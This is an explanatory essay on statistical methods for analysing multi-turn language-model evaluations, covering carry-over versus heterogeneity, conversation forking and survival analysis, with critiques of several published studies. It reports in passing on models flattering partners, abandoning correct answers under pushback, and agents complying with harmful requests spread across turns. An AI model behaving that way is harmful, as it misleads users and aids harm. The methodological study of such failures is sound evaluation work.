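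Models had distinct styles when debating themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for meta-commentary, and the next highest model, Qwen 3.5, averaged 0.12. Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement and Grok 4.1 scored 0.12. To measure a partner's influence on a model, Ko and Geiping subtracted the model's average score against itself from its average against that partner. Claude Haiku increased its partners' meta-commentary the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 had the largest effects on flattery.

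Because the experimenters assigned the partners, these differences are better evidence of influence than the conditional probabilities from the chat logs. However, they aren't transition probabilities, because averaging over 20 turns discards the order. The same increase could come from a partner that copies each remark immediately or from one that permanently changes style once. An analyst could use the turn-level scores to distinguish these cases by comparing a partner's meta-commentary just after Claude comments on the conversation with its meta-commentary at other turns of the same debate.

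Ko and Geiping also argue that each model has its own "attractor", a region where its debates tend to end up whatever the topic. This resembles the long-run shares of a Markov chain, which don't depend on the starting state. They represent each final reply as a point in a space of meanings. A model's separation score is the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own endpoints. All the scores exceed 1, which they take as evidence that the regions are separate.

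But the score cannot be below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would therefore score 2. The reported scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and four of the eight are below 2. A better measure of clustering, the silhouette score, was 0.07 for endpoints grouped by model, where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means well-separated ones. This was significantly above zero, so models differ in where their debates end, but the regions overlap heavily.

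## Does one bad turn cause the next, or are some conversations worse throughout?

When failures cluster within a conversation, one failure may be making the next more likely (carry-over), or the conversation may have been risky from the start (heterogeneity). The two need different remedies. Deleting a bad reply from the context could stop carry-over, but it wouldn't help with a scenario that is hard at every turn. Transition probabilities from pooled data don't show which remedy to try.

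### How heterogeneity imitates carry-over

Suppose each turn fails independently, with probability 5% in half of all conversations and 55% in the other half. No reply affects any later reply, and the overall failure rate is 30%. The probability of two failures in a row is the average of 0.05² and 0.55², which is 0.1525. Dividing by 0.30 gives a failure rate of 51% after a failure. The probability of an acceptable reply followed by a failure is (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55)/2 = 0.1475, and dividing by 0.70 gives a failure rate of 21% after an acceptable reply.

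These two rates differ by more than a factor of two because 92% of failures occur in the risky half of the conversations. A failure is evidence about which kind of conversation this is, but it doesn't raise the risk at the next turn. An analyst who saw only the two rates might conclude that it does.

A first-order Markov chain with these probabilities reproduces the overall failure rate exactly, because 0.30 × 0.51 + 0.70 × 0.21 = 0.30. Comparing average curves, as He and colleagues did, therefore can't rule out heterogeneity. It is more informative to compare failure rates two turns after a failure. Under the chain, this rate would be 0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.21 ≈ 0.36, but in the data it is still 0.51.

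| | Two groups, no carry-over | First-order chain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 30% | 30% |
| Failure rate one turn after a failure | 51% | 51% |
| Failure rate two turns after a failure | 51% | 36% |
| Failure rate five turns after a failure | 51% | 30% |
| Ten-turn conversations with no failure | 30% | 8% |

An analyst can calculate the failure rate one, two, three and more turns after a failure. If this rate stays constant and above the overall rate, lasting differences between conversations are the simplest explanation. If it falls back to the overall rate, there are probably few lasting differences. A partial fall suggests a mixture of lasting differences and dependence that fades.

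### Mover-stayer models

The mover-stayer model, which dates from 1955, adds a simple kind of heterogeneity to a Markov chain. "Movers" can change state over time, while "stayers" keep their initial state (*A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction*, 2025). In an evaluation, a stayer would be a conversation in which the model never changes sides.

Suppose half of the conversations are stayers, and in the other half, the movers, the model keeps its current side with probability 60% at each turn. Overall, it keeps its side in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of transitions. A Markov chain with that rate predicts that ten turns later the model will be on its original side in 50% of conversations. The correct figure is 75%, because it will be on its original side in all of the stayers and half of the movers.

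The share of conversations with no switches overestimates the share of stayers, because some movers happen not to switch. If movers switch with probability 10% at each turn, 39% of them will go ten turns without switching. The fitted model allows for this, but a good fit isn't evidence that two distinct types exist. Davies and Crouchley (1986), in *The Mover-Stayer Model*, found a plausible explanation for the model's good fit that doesn't require two types. For example, conversations with a 1% chance of switching at each turn are movers, but 91% of them would look like stayers in a ten-turn evaluation.

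### Modelling carry-over and heterogeneity together

Economists face the same question when they study unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment damaged their prospects or because their prospects were worse to begin with. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first "true state dependence" and the second "spurious state dependence".

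Heckman illustrates heterogeneity and true state dependence with urns from which each person repeatedly draws a ball, where red means the event happens. Under heterogeneity, people have different mixtures of balls and always put the drawn ball back. Under true state dependence, everyone starts with the same mixture, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn. Heckman also describes urns whose contents change at random between draws, regardless of what the person drew. Past draws then help predict future ones, but less and less over time. A conversation that moves into a risky topic and out again would behave this way. The failure rate after a failure would gradually fall back to the average, so a fading correlation doesn't prove carry-over.

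A regression can include both explanations:

log-odds of failure = β₀ + γ × failed before + c

Here γ measures carry-over from the previous turn, and c is the conversation's random effect. Without c, the two-group example gives an odds ratio of 3.9 for a previous failure, although the true value is 1. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, estimates that poorly accounted for differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past employment. For women past the childbearing years, an important effect remained even when the model allowed for these differences much more flexibly.

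One remedy in Heckman's paper is to estimate a separate intercept for each person. In short conversations this overcorrects. When an analyst subtracts a conversation's average from its scores, scores below the average must balance those above it, which creates a negative correlation. If turns are independent, a linear regression with a separate intercept for each conversation gives an estimated effect of −1 divided by the number of transitions, or −0.11 with ten turns and −0.25 with five. With ten turns, the estimated carry-over effect in the two-group data would therefore be +0.30 without separate intercepts and −0.11 with them, although the true effect is zero.

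A random intercept avoids this problem but creates another at the first turn. If the analysis starts at turn 2 and takes the first outcome as given, the software treats c as unrelated to that outcome. But riskier conversations are more likely to fail at turn 1. In the example, 92% of conversations that fail at turn 1 are from the risky half, compared with 32% of those that don't. The estimate of carry-over then includes some of this difference.

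Arulampalam and Stewart (2008), in *Simplified Implementation of the Heckman Estimator of the Dynamic Probit Model*, compare three corrections for this "initial conditions problem". Heckman's adds an equation for the first outcome, in which the random effect can have a different strength. Orme's adds a correction term calculated from a separate model of the first outcome. Wooldridge's includes the first outcome as a predictor at every later turn, which is easy to do in lme4:

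```
glmer(fail ~ failed_before + failed_first + (1 | conversation),
      family = binomial, data = turns_2_onwards)
```

In their simulations, none of the three corrections was best in every case, and all were usually satisfactory unless there were very few time periods. Evaluators who score a conversation from its first turn can more simply keep turn 1 in the data and set "failed before" to 0, since nothing came before it. This assumes that c has as large an effect at turn 1 as at later turns. Evaluators whose chat logs begin partway through a conversation need one of the three corrections.

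### What the scores can't settle

Even these models need assumptions to separate the two explanations. Suppose each conversation has an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. At each turn a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour, and the reply fails if the ball is red. Every failure then makes all later failures more likely. Now suppose instead that earlier turns have no effect and each conversation has a fixed risk of failure per turn, equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The two processes produce every possible sequence of failures and acceptable replies with exactly the same probability, so no analysis of the scores could tell them apart, however many conversations there were. For example, the probability of two failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 with the urn, and with fixed risks it is the average of the squared risks, which is also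 1/3.

This is a realistic worry for language models, because Nam and colleagues found that carry-over accumulated in most of their experiments. The regression above assumes that carry-over acts only through the previous turn, so it would count most of an accumulating effect as heterogeneity. It also assumes a particular distribution for the random effects. Without that assumption, data with yes-or-no outcomes generally determine only a range for the effects, according to *Nonlinear panel data analysis*.

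Unlike economists, evaluators can run the same scenario again. Carry-over can't pass from one run to another, so if failures in one run predict failures in other runs of the same scenario, scenarios must differ in risk. In the two-group example, if the groups are two kinds of scenario, then after a failure in one run, the failure rate in the next run is 51% too. However, repeated runs don't reveal differences that arise within a run, such as a simulated user happening on a persuasive argument.

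### Forking a conversation

An experiment can answer the question more directly. The evaluator forks a conversation as follows:

1. Take a conversation up to turn t.
2. Make two copies that differ only in the model's reply at turn t, which is a failure in one copy and acceptable in the other.
3. Add the same next user message to both copies.
4. Sample many replies from each copy and compare the failure rates.

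In the two-group example, both copies would fail at the same rate, either 5% or 55% depending on the group. If the chain were the true process, the rates would be 51% and 21%.

With 50 replies per copy, the standard error of the difference for a single fork is at most 10 percentage points. Sampling more replies would reduce that error but wouldn't show how large the difference is in other conversations. It's better to fork many conversations, average the differences, and calculate the standard error from their spread. Taking both versions of the reply from real runs of the model keeps the histories realistic.

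When the turns are separate questions, shuffling them is an easier way to remove some of the confounding, because neighbouring requests in a random order are, on average, no more alike than distant ones. Simhi and colleagues did not use a random order.

### The user's next message

An experiment that holds the next user message fixed measures only the direct effect of the earlier reply. In a real conversation, the reply also affects what the user writes. Suppose users challenge the model 80% of the time after a failure and 40% of the time after an acceptable reply. Suppose also that the model fails at 40% of challenged turns and 10% of the others, whether or not its earlier reply failed. The failure rate is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% after a failure and 22% after an acceptable reply. The total effect of a failure is 12 percentage points, all of it due to the change in how often users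 challenge the model.

If an analyst adjusts for whether the user's next message is a challenge, the estimated effect of a first failure on later turns falls to zero. This correctly indicates that the model doesn't copy its own failures, but it understates how much a first failure damages the rest of the conversation because it excludes damage that comes through the user's challenge.

The adjustment can also introduce bias, even for the direct effect. If some users are pushier than others, a challenge after an acceptable reply is more likely to come from a pushy user, because most others would not have challenged the reply. If pushy users also argue more effectively, comparing only challenged turns would make acceptable replies look riskier than they are and carry-over look smaller. An analyst should, however, adjust for the user's message before the reply, because it may have caused that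 reply to fail and a user who insists once will often insist again.

An evaluator with a simulated user can estimate the direct effect by sending the same next message in both copies of the conversation, and the total effect by letting the simulated user respond to each copy separately. The shared message has to make sense in both copies, so "Thanks for finally agreeing" would be a poor choice if the model refused in one of them.

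### Experiments that replace earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited finished conversations in which the user had revealed a task piece by piece. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on six kinds of task. When they replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged" and regenerated the final answer, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts help the model write a program. In a subset of 264 conversations, padding the replacement to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the shorter history doesn't explain the gain.

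They also replaced one reply at a time, replayed the recorded user messages and let the model rewrite everything after the edit. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. This figure is a poor measure of carry-over because the conversations were chosen for their bad results, so many would improve on a second attempt without any edit, and each one had about six attempts. If every attempt had a 16% chance of improving by luck, 1 − 0.84⁶ = 65% of conversations would improve at least once.

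The control experiment is better evidence. For 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations, Li and colleagues also regenerated the later replies without editing anything. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average than these controls, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference. Earlier replies therefore affect later ones in these conversations, but most individual replies have no effect on them. These effects are direct, because the user's messages stayed the same.

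*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) shows the contrast between observed and experimental evidence most clearly. It tested 18 models on questions about videos, giving the clues either all at once or one per turn. Average accuracy was 50.0% when the clues came all at once and 39.3% when they came one per turn. Repeating a wrong answer also seemed to make models less likely to abandon it. They abandoned a wrong answer 61.5% of the time after giving it once, 44.4% after twice, 32.9% after three times and 23.5% after four or more.

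Suresh and colleagues point out that this pattern mixes the influence of earlier answers with the difficulty of the questions. Difficulty alone could explain nearly all of it. If each question has its own fixed probability that the model abandons a wrong answer, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution chosen to match the first two figures, the predicted rate is 35% after three wrong answers and about 25–28% after four or more. These predictions are close to the observed rates, though they assume no carry-over from earlier answers.

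Their edits nevertheless show that carry-over is real. When they deleted the earlier replies in 3,218 test cases, final accuracy rose by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points in all six models tested. Planting a wrong answer in the earlier replies instead lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In a smaller test, where the user chose each clue to refute the model's latest wrong guess, deletion raised accuracy by 6.7 to 14.7 points for three models. Even in that test, the edited and unedited versions contained the same clues, so the result is again a direct effect.

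Replacements that seem neutral can themselves affect the results. Replacing the earlier replies with "Noted." raised accuracy in four models, but Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 7.9% because it answered "Noted." to about two-thirds of the final questions. An evaluator should therefore try more than one replacement.

### Fixed histories and histories the model wrote

An experimenter can also supply the whole history. Sinha and colleagues did this in their running-sum task to separate the effect of errors from the effect of length. If accuracy drops between turn 1 and turn 100 with an error-free history, the cause must be something other than earlier mistakes, most likely length. Any further drop when they added wrong answers to the history is carry-over. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, so nearly all of their drop with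 wrong answers in the history was carry-over. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise, one mistake would have made every later answer wrong even if the model added correctly from then on.

Fixed histories show what would happen at a chosen error rate, but the model may rarely produce such a history itself. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the same dialogues to compare a history of the model's own replies with a history of the correct transmissions. With light prompts, the model produced equally good sequences of replies from either history. With an over-specified prompt, its replies got much worse within ten turns and never recovered when the history contained its own replies, but they stayed steady over all 36 turns when the history contained the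 correct transmissions. Once the model had replied with only "Roger", it was more likely to do so again.

That comparison is more realistic but harder to interpret. A correct history also gives the model good examples to copy, so the gap combines the harm from the model's mistakes with the benefit of those examples. The gap also depends on the prompt, so a test with a single prompt could have found either a large effect or none.

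For agents that act on files or websites, editing the transcript changes only the record of a mistake. A wrongly deleted file is still missing after the evaluator removes the deletion from the transcript. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varies the record of the error and its real consequence separately, and its title gives the main result. An agent that can't see its earlier mistake may have no reason to repair the damage.

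## How is the time to the first failure analysed?

Some failures do their harm the first time they happen. If a model reveals someone's home address at turn 6, good replies at turns 7 to 10 don't undo it. Survival analysis, which was developed to study how long patients live, estimates how many turns pass before such an event. Unlike a plain average of failure times, it can use conversations that end before any failure.

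### Event, clock and censoring

The event can be anything an evaluator can assign to a specific turn. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), it is a simulated user running out of patience and ending the session, within a limit of 50 turns. Half of the sessions had ended by about turn 15 for the three best models, and by about turn 10 for the others. These results measure how long such a user would stay, not how long a model follows every instruction.

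Time to the first failure is usually counted in turns, but other units sometimes make more sense. *CulSTAR* (2026) tests whether a model keeps its replies consistent with a cultural setting. It counts only the turns at which a given cultural requirement applies, so turns about other things can't make the model look more consistent. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily AI agents assist with harmful tasks. It counts attempts, each a new conversation of up to ten turns, so its hazard is a risk per attempt.

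Censoring happens when a conversation ends or reaches the turn limit before any failure is seen. The analyst then knows only that any first failure would have come later. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) fitted a survival model to 36 donated chat histories and counted the end of each history as the moment the student stopped using ChatGPT, instead of treating it as censored. As the paper acknowledges, a student who kept using ChatGPT after donating the history would appear to have left.

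Averaging the time to the first failure requires an invented value for censored conversations. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged models' correct answers in eight follow-up rounds and averaged the round at which correctness first changed. For conversations with no change, their formula uses 9, but their text uses −1. If correctness never changed in half of the conversations and first changed at round 3 on average in the rest, the overall average would be 6 by the formula and 1 by the text.

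### A life table

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 conversations. The model first fails at turn 1 in 10 of them and at turn 2 in another 9. Then 31 conversations end early without a failure, and the model fails at turn 3 in 10 of the remaining 50.

| Turn | Conversations at risk | First failures | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 64.8% |

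The hazard, as before, is first failures divided by conversations at risk. Survival is the probability of getting through that turn without having failed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival multiplies the chances of avoiding failure at each turn so far, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 for turn 3. It implies that 35.2% of conversations would fail by turn 3, whereas the raw share is 29 out of 100, or 29%. The raw share is lower because it counts the 31 conversations that ended early as if they had got through turn 3. Leaving them out would give 29 out of 69, or 42%, which is too high because it ignores the two turns those conversations completed without failing.

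The standard error of the survival estimate is

survival × √(sum over turns of failures/(at risk × (at risk − failures)))

which is 5.6 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval for the share of failures therefore runs from about 24% to 46%. This formula assumes that conversations are independent. If several are runs of the same scenario, the analyst should resample whole scenarios instead.

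If every conversation runs until it fails or reaches the same turn limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival at each turn equals the raw share of conversations that have not yet failed. In such studies, survival analysis shows when conversations fail but doesn't change the estimate of how many fail.

Restricted mean survival time summarises the curve in one number, the average number of failure-free turns up to a chosen limit. In the example it is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.648 = 2.36 turns out of 3. Some software also counts the turn of the failure, which gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so evaluators should state which version they use. The measure is useful when fewer than half of the conversations fail, because the median failure time is then unknown. Talokar and colleagues add up the opposite shares, those of scenarios in which the agent has fully complied by each attempt, so a higher total means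 that the agent complies sooner.

### Regression models for the hazard

To find out what raises or lowers the hazard, an analyst can fit a logistic regression with one row per turn, up to the first failure or the end of the conversation. The outcome is 1 at the turn of the first failure and 0 at all earlier turns. The example gives 100 + 90 + 50 = 240 rows, of which 29 have a 1. To compare two language models, the formula is

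log-odds of a first failure at turn t = αₜ + β × model

where αₜ is a separate intercept for each turn. In R:

```
glm(fail ~ factor(turn) + model, family = binomial,
    data = turns_until_first_failure)
```

Rows from the same conversation don't need a correction for dependence here. If the hazards at turns 1 to 3 are h₁, h₂ and h₃, a conversation first fails at turn 3 with probability (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × h₃, which is also the probability of three independent rows with outcomes 0, 0 and 1. The analyst should still cluster the standard errors by scenario. The intercepts describe a changing group of conversations, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that constant, rising and falling individual hazards can all produce the same pooled curve.

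A Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard of any shape by a factor that depends on the predictors. At each failure, it compares the predictors of the conversation that failed with those of all conversations still at risk. Talokar and colleagues gave each harmful scenario its own baseline hazard, so they compared languages only within the same scenario.

The original Cox model assumes that no two failures happen at the same time, but when time is counted in turns, many conversations fail at the same turn. Software handles these ties in different ways. Suppose model A has a hazard of 20% at every turn and model B has a hazard of 40%. Breslow's method gives an estimated hazard ratio of 2.0. Efron's gives about 2.3, close to the value for a continuous process observed only at whole turns. The logistic regression above gives an odds ratio of 2.7. All three describe the same data, so it's a mistake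 to compare ratios from different studies without checking how the analysts calculated them.

**Accelerated failure time models.** These models describe the time to failure directly:

log(time to failure) = μ + σ × error

The predictors change μ, which stretches or shrinks the time to failure. An acceleration factor of 2 would raise a median of 3 turns to 6. The analyst's choice of error distribution determines whether failure times are Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic. These distributions are continuous and have no upper limit, so they suit an eight-turn test poorly. Any predicted median beyond turn 8 is an extrapolation.

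### When conversations end for a reason

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that conversations that ended early would have gone on to fail at the same rate as those that continued. In the life table, this means that 20% of the 31 conversations that ended early, or 6.2, would have failed at turn 3, which brings the total number of failures to 29 + 6.2 = 35.2. The correct figure would be 29% if none of the 31 would have failed and 60% if all of them would have. The data alone can't narrow this range.

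Information about the conversations can help correct for those that end early. Suppose that 40 of the 81 conversations still going after turn 2 have hostile users and 41 have friendly ones. Of the 31 that end early, 25 have hostile users. At turn 3, the model fails in 6 of the remaining 15 conversations with hostile users (40%) and in 4 of the 35 with friendly users (11%). Applying these rates to the original 40 and 41 gives about 20.7 failures instead of 16.2, and the estimated share of failures by turn 3 rises from 35.2% to 39.7%. This correction works only if, among users of the same type, leaving is unrelated to the risk of failure.

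The right answer also depends on why the conversations ended. If the evaluator ran out of budget, the later failures were unobserved. But if the users left, there was no turn 3 at which the model could fail, so leaving is a competing event. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, describes the task in such cases as predicting which event comes first and when.

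With competing events, the share of conversations in which the model fails before the user leaves is

1 × 10% + 0.9 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 29%

Each term multiplies the share of conversations still going by the hazard. The sum of these terms is the number to use for forecasting how many users will see a failure by turn 3. The 35.2% figure assumes that nobody leaves. It can be better for comparing models, because a model that drives users away quickly has fewer chances to fail. According to *Survival Models* (2024), fitting a separate survival model for each event doesn't solve the problem, because the risks are seldom independent.

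### Does topic drift protect a conversation?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, on the benchmark of 700 multiple-choice questions from *Firm or Fickle?*. They kept the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. In these, the model then faced up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or an appeal to majority opinion. The event was the first wrong answer, and they censored conversations that had no wrong answer by round 8.

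The main predictors measure how much the meaning of the user's messages changes. Prompt-to-prompt drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two successive messages. Cumulative drift is the sum of these values up to the current round. A third measure compares each message's embedding with the average of all earlier ones.

In the Cox model, the hazard ratios for prompt-to-prompt drift were about 1.2 for Gemini, 2.3 for GPT-OSS, 2.8 for Qwen, 3.2 for Llama 4 and 4.6 for GPT-4o. For cumulative drift, they were roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that abrupt shifts are "catastrophic" while gradual drift is "highly protective", perhaps because models adapt to a changing conversation.

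In the accelerated failure time models, cumulative drift would look protective even if it had no effect, because the models use drift summed over the whole conversation, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate it. Suppose every message after the first adds 0.5. A conversation that fails at round 2 then has a total of 0.5, and one that lasts eight rounds has 3.5. Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias. Patients who have received ten doses of a drug, for example, must have lived long enough to receive them. Summing drift over all eight rounds of every conversation would instead include messages sent after the failure, which can't have influenced it. An analyst can avoid the bias by measuring drift up to a fixed round, such as round 3, and then following only the conversations that haven't failed by then.

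The Cox model doesn't have this problem, because it updates drift at every round and compares conversations that have reached the same round. But its result has at least two other possible explanations.

The choice of messages could make cumulative drift predict a lower hazard even if the language models didn't adapt at all. The eight challenges are fixed templates, so drift depends mostly on which templates the user has sent and in what order. The statistical model has no predictor for the type of challenge. Suppose two of the eight are unusually persuasive and also worded very differently from the rest, and each of the eight appears once in random order. A conversation that has survived both by round 4 has high cumulative drift and only mild challenges left. A conversation that has had neither has lower drift and a 50% chance of getting one of them at round 5, so it is more likely to fail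 then. The statistical model does control for the latest shift in meaning, but this solves the problem only if that shift captures how persuasive a message is.

Selection among the survivors could have the same effect. Suppose a model never gives in on half of the questions, and gives in to 50% of abrupt shifts on the other half. Its hazard at a first abrupt shift is 25%. Only a third of the conversations that survive this shift involve the vulnerable questions, so the hazard at the next abrupt shift is 17%. Past drift would seem to have reduced the risk by a third, although the model has not changed. The Cox model behind the reported ratios includes the subject and difficulty of a question, but no random effect for the conversation or the question.

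The ratios are also easy to misread because an abrupt shift raises both prompt-to-prompt drift and cumulative drift. For Gemini, the combined ratio is at most about 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so an abrupt shift slightly lowers the estimated hazard when the third measure is held fixed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such shifts are catastrophic for all models.

The evidence for protection is therefore weak. A more informative analysis would include the type of each challenge and compare different orders of the same challenges on the same question.

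One passage seems to show the opposite, but it probably groups conversations by each statistical model's predicted risk rather than by drift. It reports that conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones. However, the median for the first group varies from 4.1 to 4.6 depending on the statistical model. If the groups were based on drift, they would contain the same conversations every time and the observed median wouldn't change. If they were based on predicted risk, the result shows that the predictions have some value, but not whether drift helps or harms.

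### Why the final-round errors are close to zero

Li, Krishnan and Padman also compared how well their statistical models predict failures in held-out conversations. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs in which the conversation with the higher predicted risk fails first, and guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome (1 if the conversation survived, 0 if it failed), so lower is better. A random survival forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

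| Type of model | Concordance | Average Brier score | Brier score at round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861–0.868 | 0.343–0.344 | 0.445–0.446 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.869–0.874 | 0.175–0.187 | 0.000–0.062 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 | 0.084 |

They attribute the low scores of the accelerated failure time models to the models' ability to capture risk that grows during a conversation. But a model could score 0.000 only by predicting every conversation correctly and with certainty, including those that get through all eight rounds without failing. Adding 41 more features also left the round-8 scores of the log-normal and log-logistic models unchanged to three decimals.

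A more likely explanation is that every conversation scored at round 8 was given the same outcome. Nobody observed any conversation beyond that round, so checking whether the recorded time is greater than 8 gives "no" every time, even for conversations that never failed. A statistical model that predicts almost no survival then gets a nearly perfect score. The Cox scores fit this explanation too. A predicted survival of 67% might be sensible, but it scores 0.67² = 0.45 against a conversation counted as failed. Predicting 50% for every conversation always scores 0.25, which is better than the Cox models' average.

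The comparison therefore doesn't show that accelerated failure time models are better for this kind of data. Their concordance is also hard to interpret, because summed drift depends partly on how long a conversation lasted.

The theoretical argument for these models is also flawed. Tests suggested that the effect of prompt-to-prompt drift changes over time, which violates the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that the risk of failure accelerates, but this doesn't follow, because the assumption is only that the ratio between hazards stays constant over time. The baseline hazard in a Cox model can rise or fall freely. The Weibull model, which they selected as the best accelerated failure time model, also assumes proportional hazards.

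### Waiting for the second marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits or claims the smaller reward, which ends the episode. Eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, produced 84,540 trajectories under 64 combinations of conditions. Some agents had a persona, such as a child or someone who craves marshmallows, and some could see what their peers were doing.

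In the discrete-time hazard model, the odds of claiming at a given step were 8.65 times as high with a child persona as with an adult persona, and 5.60 times as high with a senior persona. Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding multiplied the odds by 1.10.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe three hazard shapes:

- **Near-flat:** the risk stays low throughout, as for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.
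- **Early spike:** most of the risk comes in the first few steps, as for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
- **Bi-modal:** the risk is high at the start and rises again near the end, as for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

The paper gives no formal rule for assigning models to these shapes, and it groups two of the eight models inconsistently. Qwen3 is near-flat in one table but has an early spike in the appendix. DeepSeek 3.1 has an early spike in the text but is in a separate "context-sensitive" group in the table. GPT-4o mini contributed only 15 of the 13,780 claims with a labelled reason. That is enough to show that its risk is low, but fewer than one claim per step gives little evidence about the shape of its hazard.

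The reasons agents gave also changed over time. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% of claims in steps 0–5 and 16.0% in steps 14–19. Because different models tend to claim at different times and for different reasons, this shift could occur even if no model changed its reasons.

Agents that see one another's choices are not independent, and the analysis doesn't seem to account for this. Bogdanov and colleagues report no group sizes, no random effect for groups and no cluster-robust standard errors. With groups of ten and an ICC of 0.1, for example, the design effect for a comparison between groups would be 1.9, and the correct standard error would be 1.4 times the pooled one.

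The published figures also overstate the precision of the comparison between isolated agents and those that saw their peers. The coefficient for isolated agents is −0.009, with a p-value of 0.514, which implies a standard error of about 0.014. Even if the trajectories were fully independent, 14,025 claims couldn't give a standard error below 2/√14,025 = 0.017 for a yes-or-no factor.

Peers may have influenced agents even though the coefficient is small. About 82.7% of agents that saw their peers waited until the end, compared with 82.2% of isolated agents. But if a claim encourages other agents to claim and waiting encourages them to wait, groups will differ more from one another while the average hardly changes. Comparing the variation between groups could reveal this. The stated reasons show some sign of influence, since agents that saw their peers cited peer behaviour in 5.0% of their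 claims.

Some of the paper's summary numbers also appear inconsistent. It reports that 17.6% of agents claimed, but 14,025 out of 84,540 is 16.6%. The higher figure is probably an unweighted average over conditions. The reported restricted mean survival time is 16.47 steps, but the 82.45% of agents that waited to the end would alone contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49 steps, which is more than the total. A mean of 16.47 is possible if the curve covers 19 steps, which would fit the numbering from 0 to 19. But then the agents that claimed did so after 4.6 steps on average, which is incompatible with their reported median of about 17 steps.

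### What happens after the first failure

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models, which process images and text, to handle harmful requests spread over dialogues of 1 to 10 turns. A judge scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, and the first score below 2 counted as a failure. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival to turn 8 rose from 6.0% for the original 3-billion-parameter model to 67.7% for the trained one.

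Not all of these failures were harmful replies. A refusal without an explanation also counts as a failure, because the judge's instructions assign it a score of 0 or 1. When Hu and colleagues counted only scores below 0 as failures, a trained model's survival to turn 10 was 80% instead of 71%. About a third of its failures were therefore replies with a score of 0 or 1.

Censoring matters here because the dialogues vary in length. In the original 3-billion-parameter model, 82.1% of dialogues contained an unsafe reply, while the survival curve implies that 94.0% would have failed by turn 8. The survival estimate is higher because short dialogues give the model fewer chances to fail. It may be too high or too low if dialogues of different lengths also differ in risk. For example, a dialogue planned for four turns probably reaches the harmful request sooner than one planned for ten.

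The trained model's two figures are almost the same, 32.2% and 32.3%. Censoring has little effect when most failures come before many dialogues have ended. If both figures use the same definition of failure, this suggests that most of the trained model's remaining failures came early. Hu and colleagues say that training shifts failures to later turns, but these figures are better evidence that it made failures rarer.

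The survival curves also leave out recovery after the first failure. The original model gave an unsafe reply at the final turn in 55.7% of dialogues, and the trained model did so in 2.6%. Among dialogues with at least one unsafe reply, the share that ended with a safe reply was therefore about 32% before training and 92% after. A first-failure analysis treats a dialogue with one unsafe reply the same as one that stays unsafe to the end, and it counts a single false alarm by the judge as a permanent failure.

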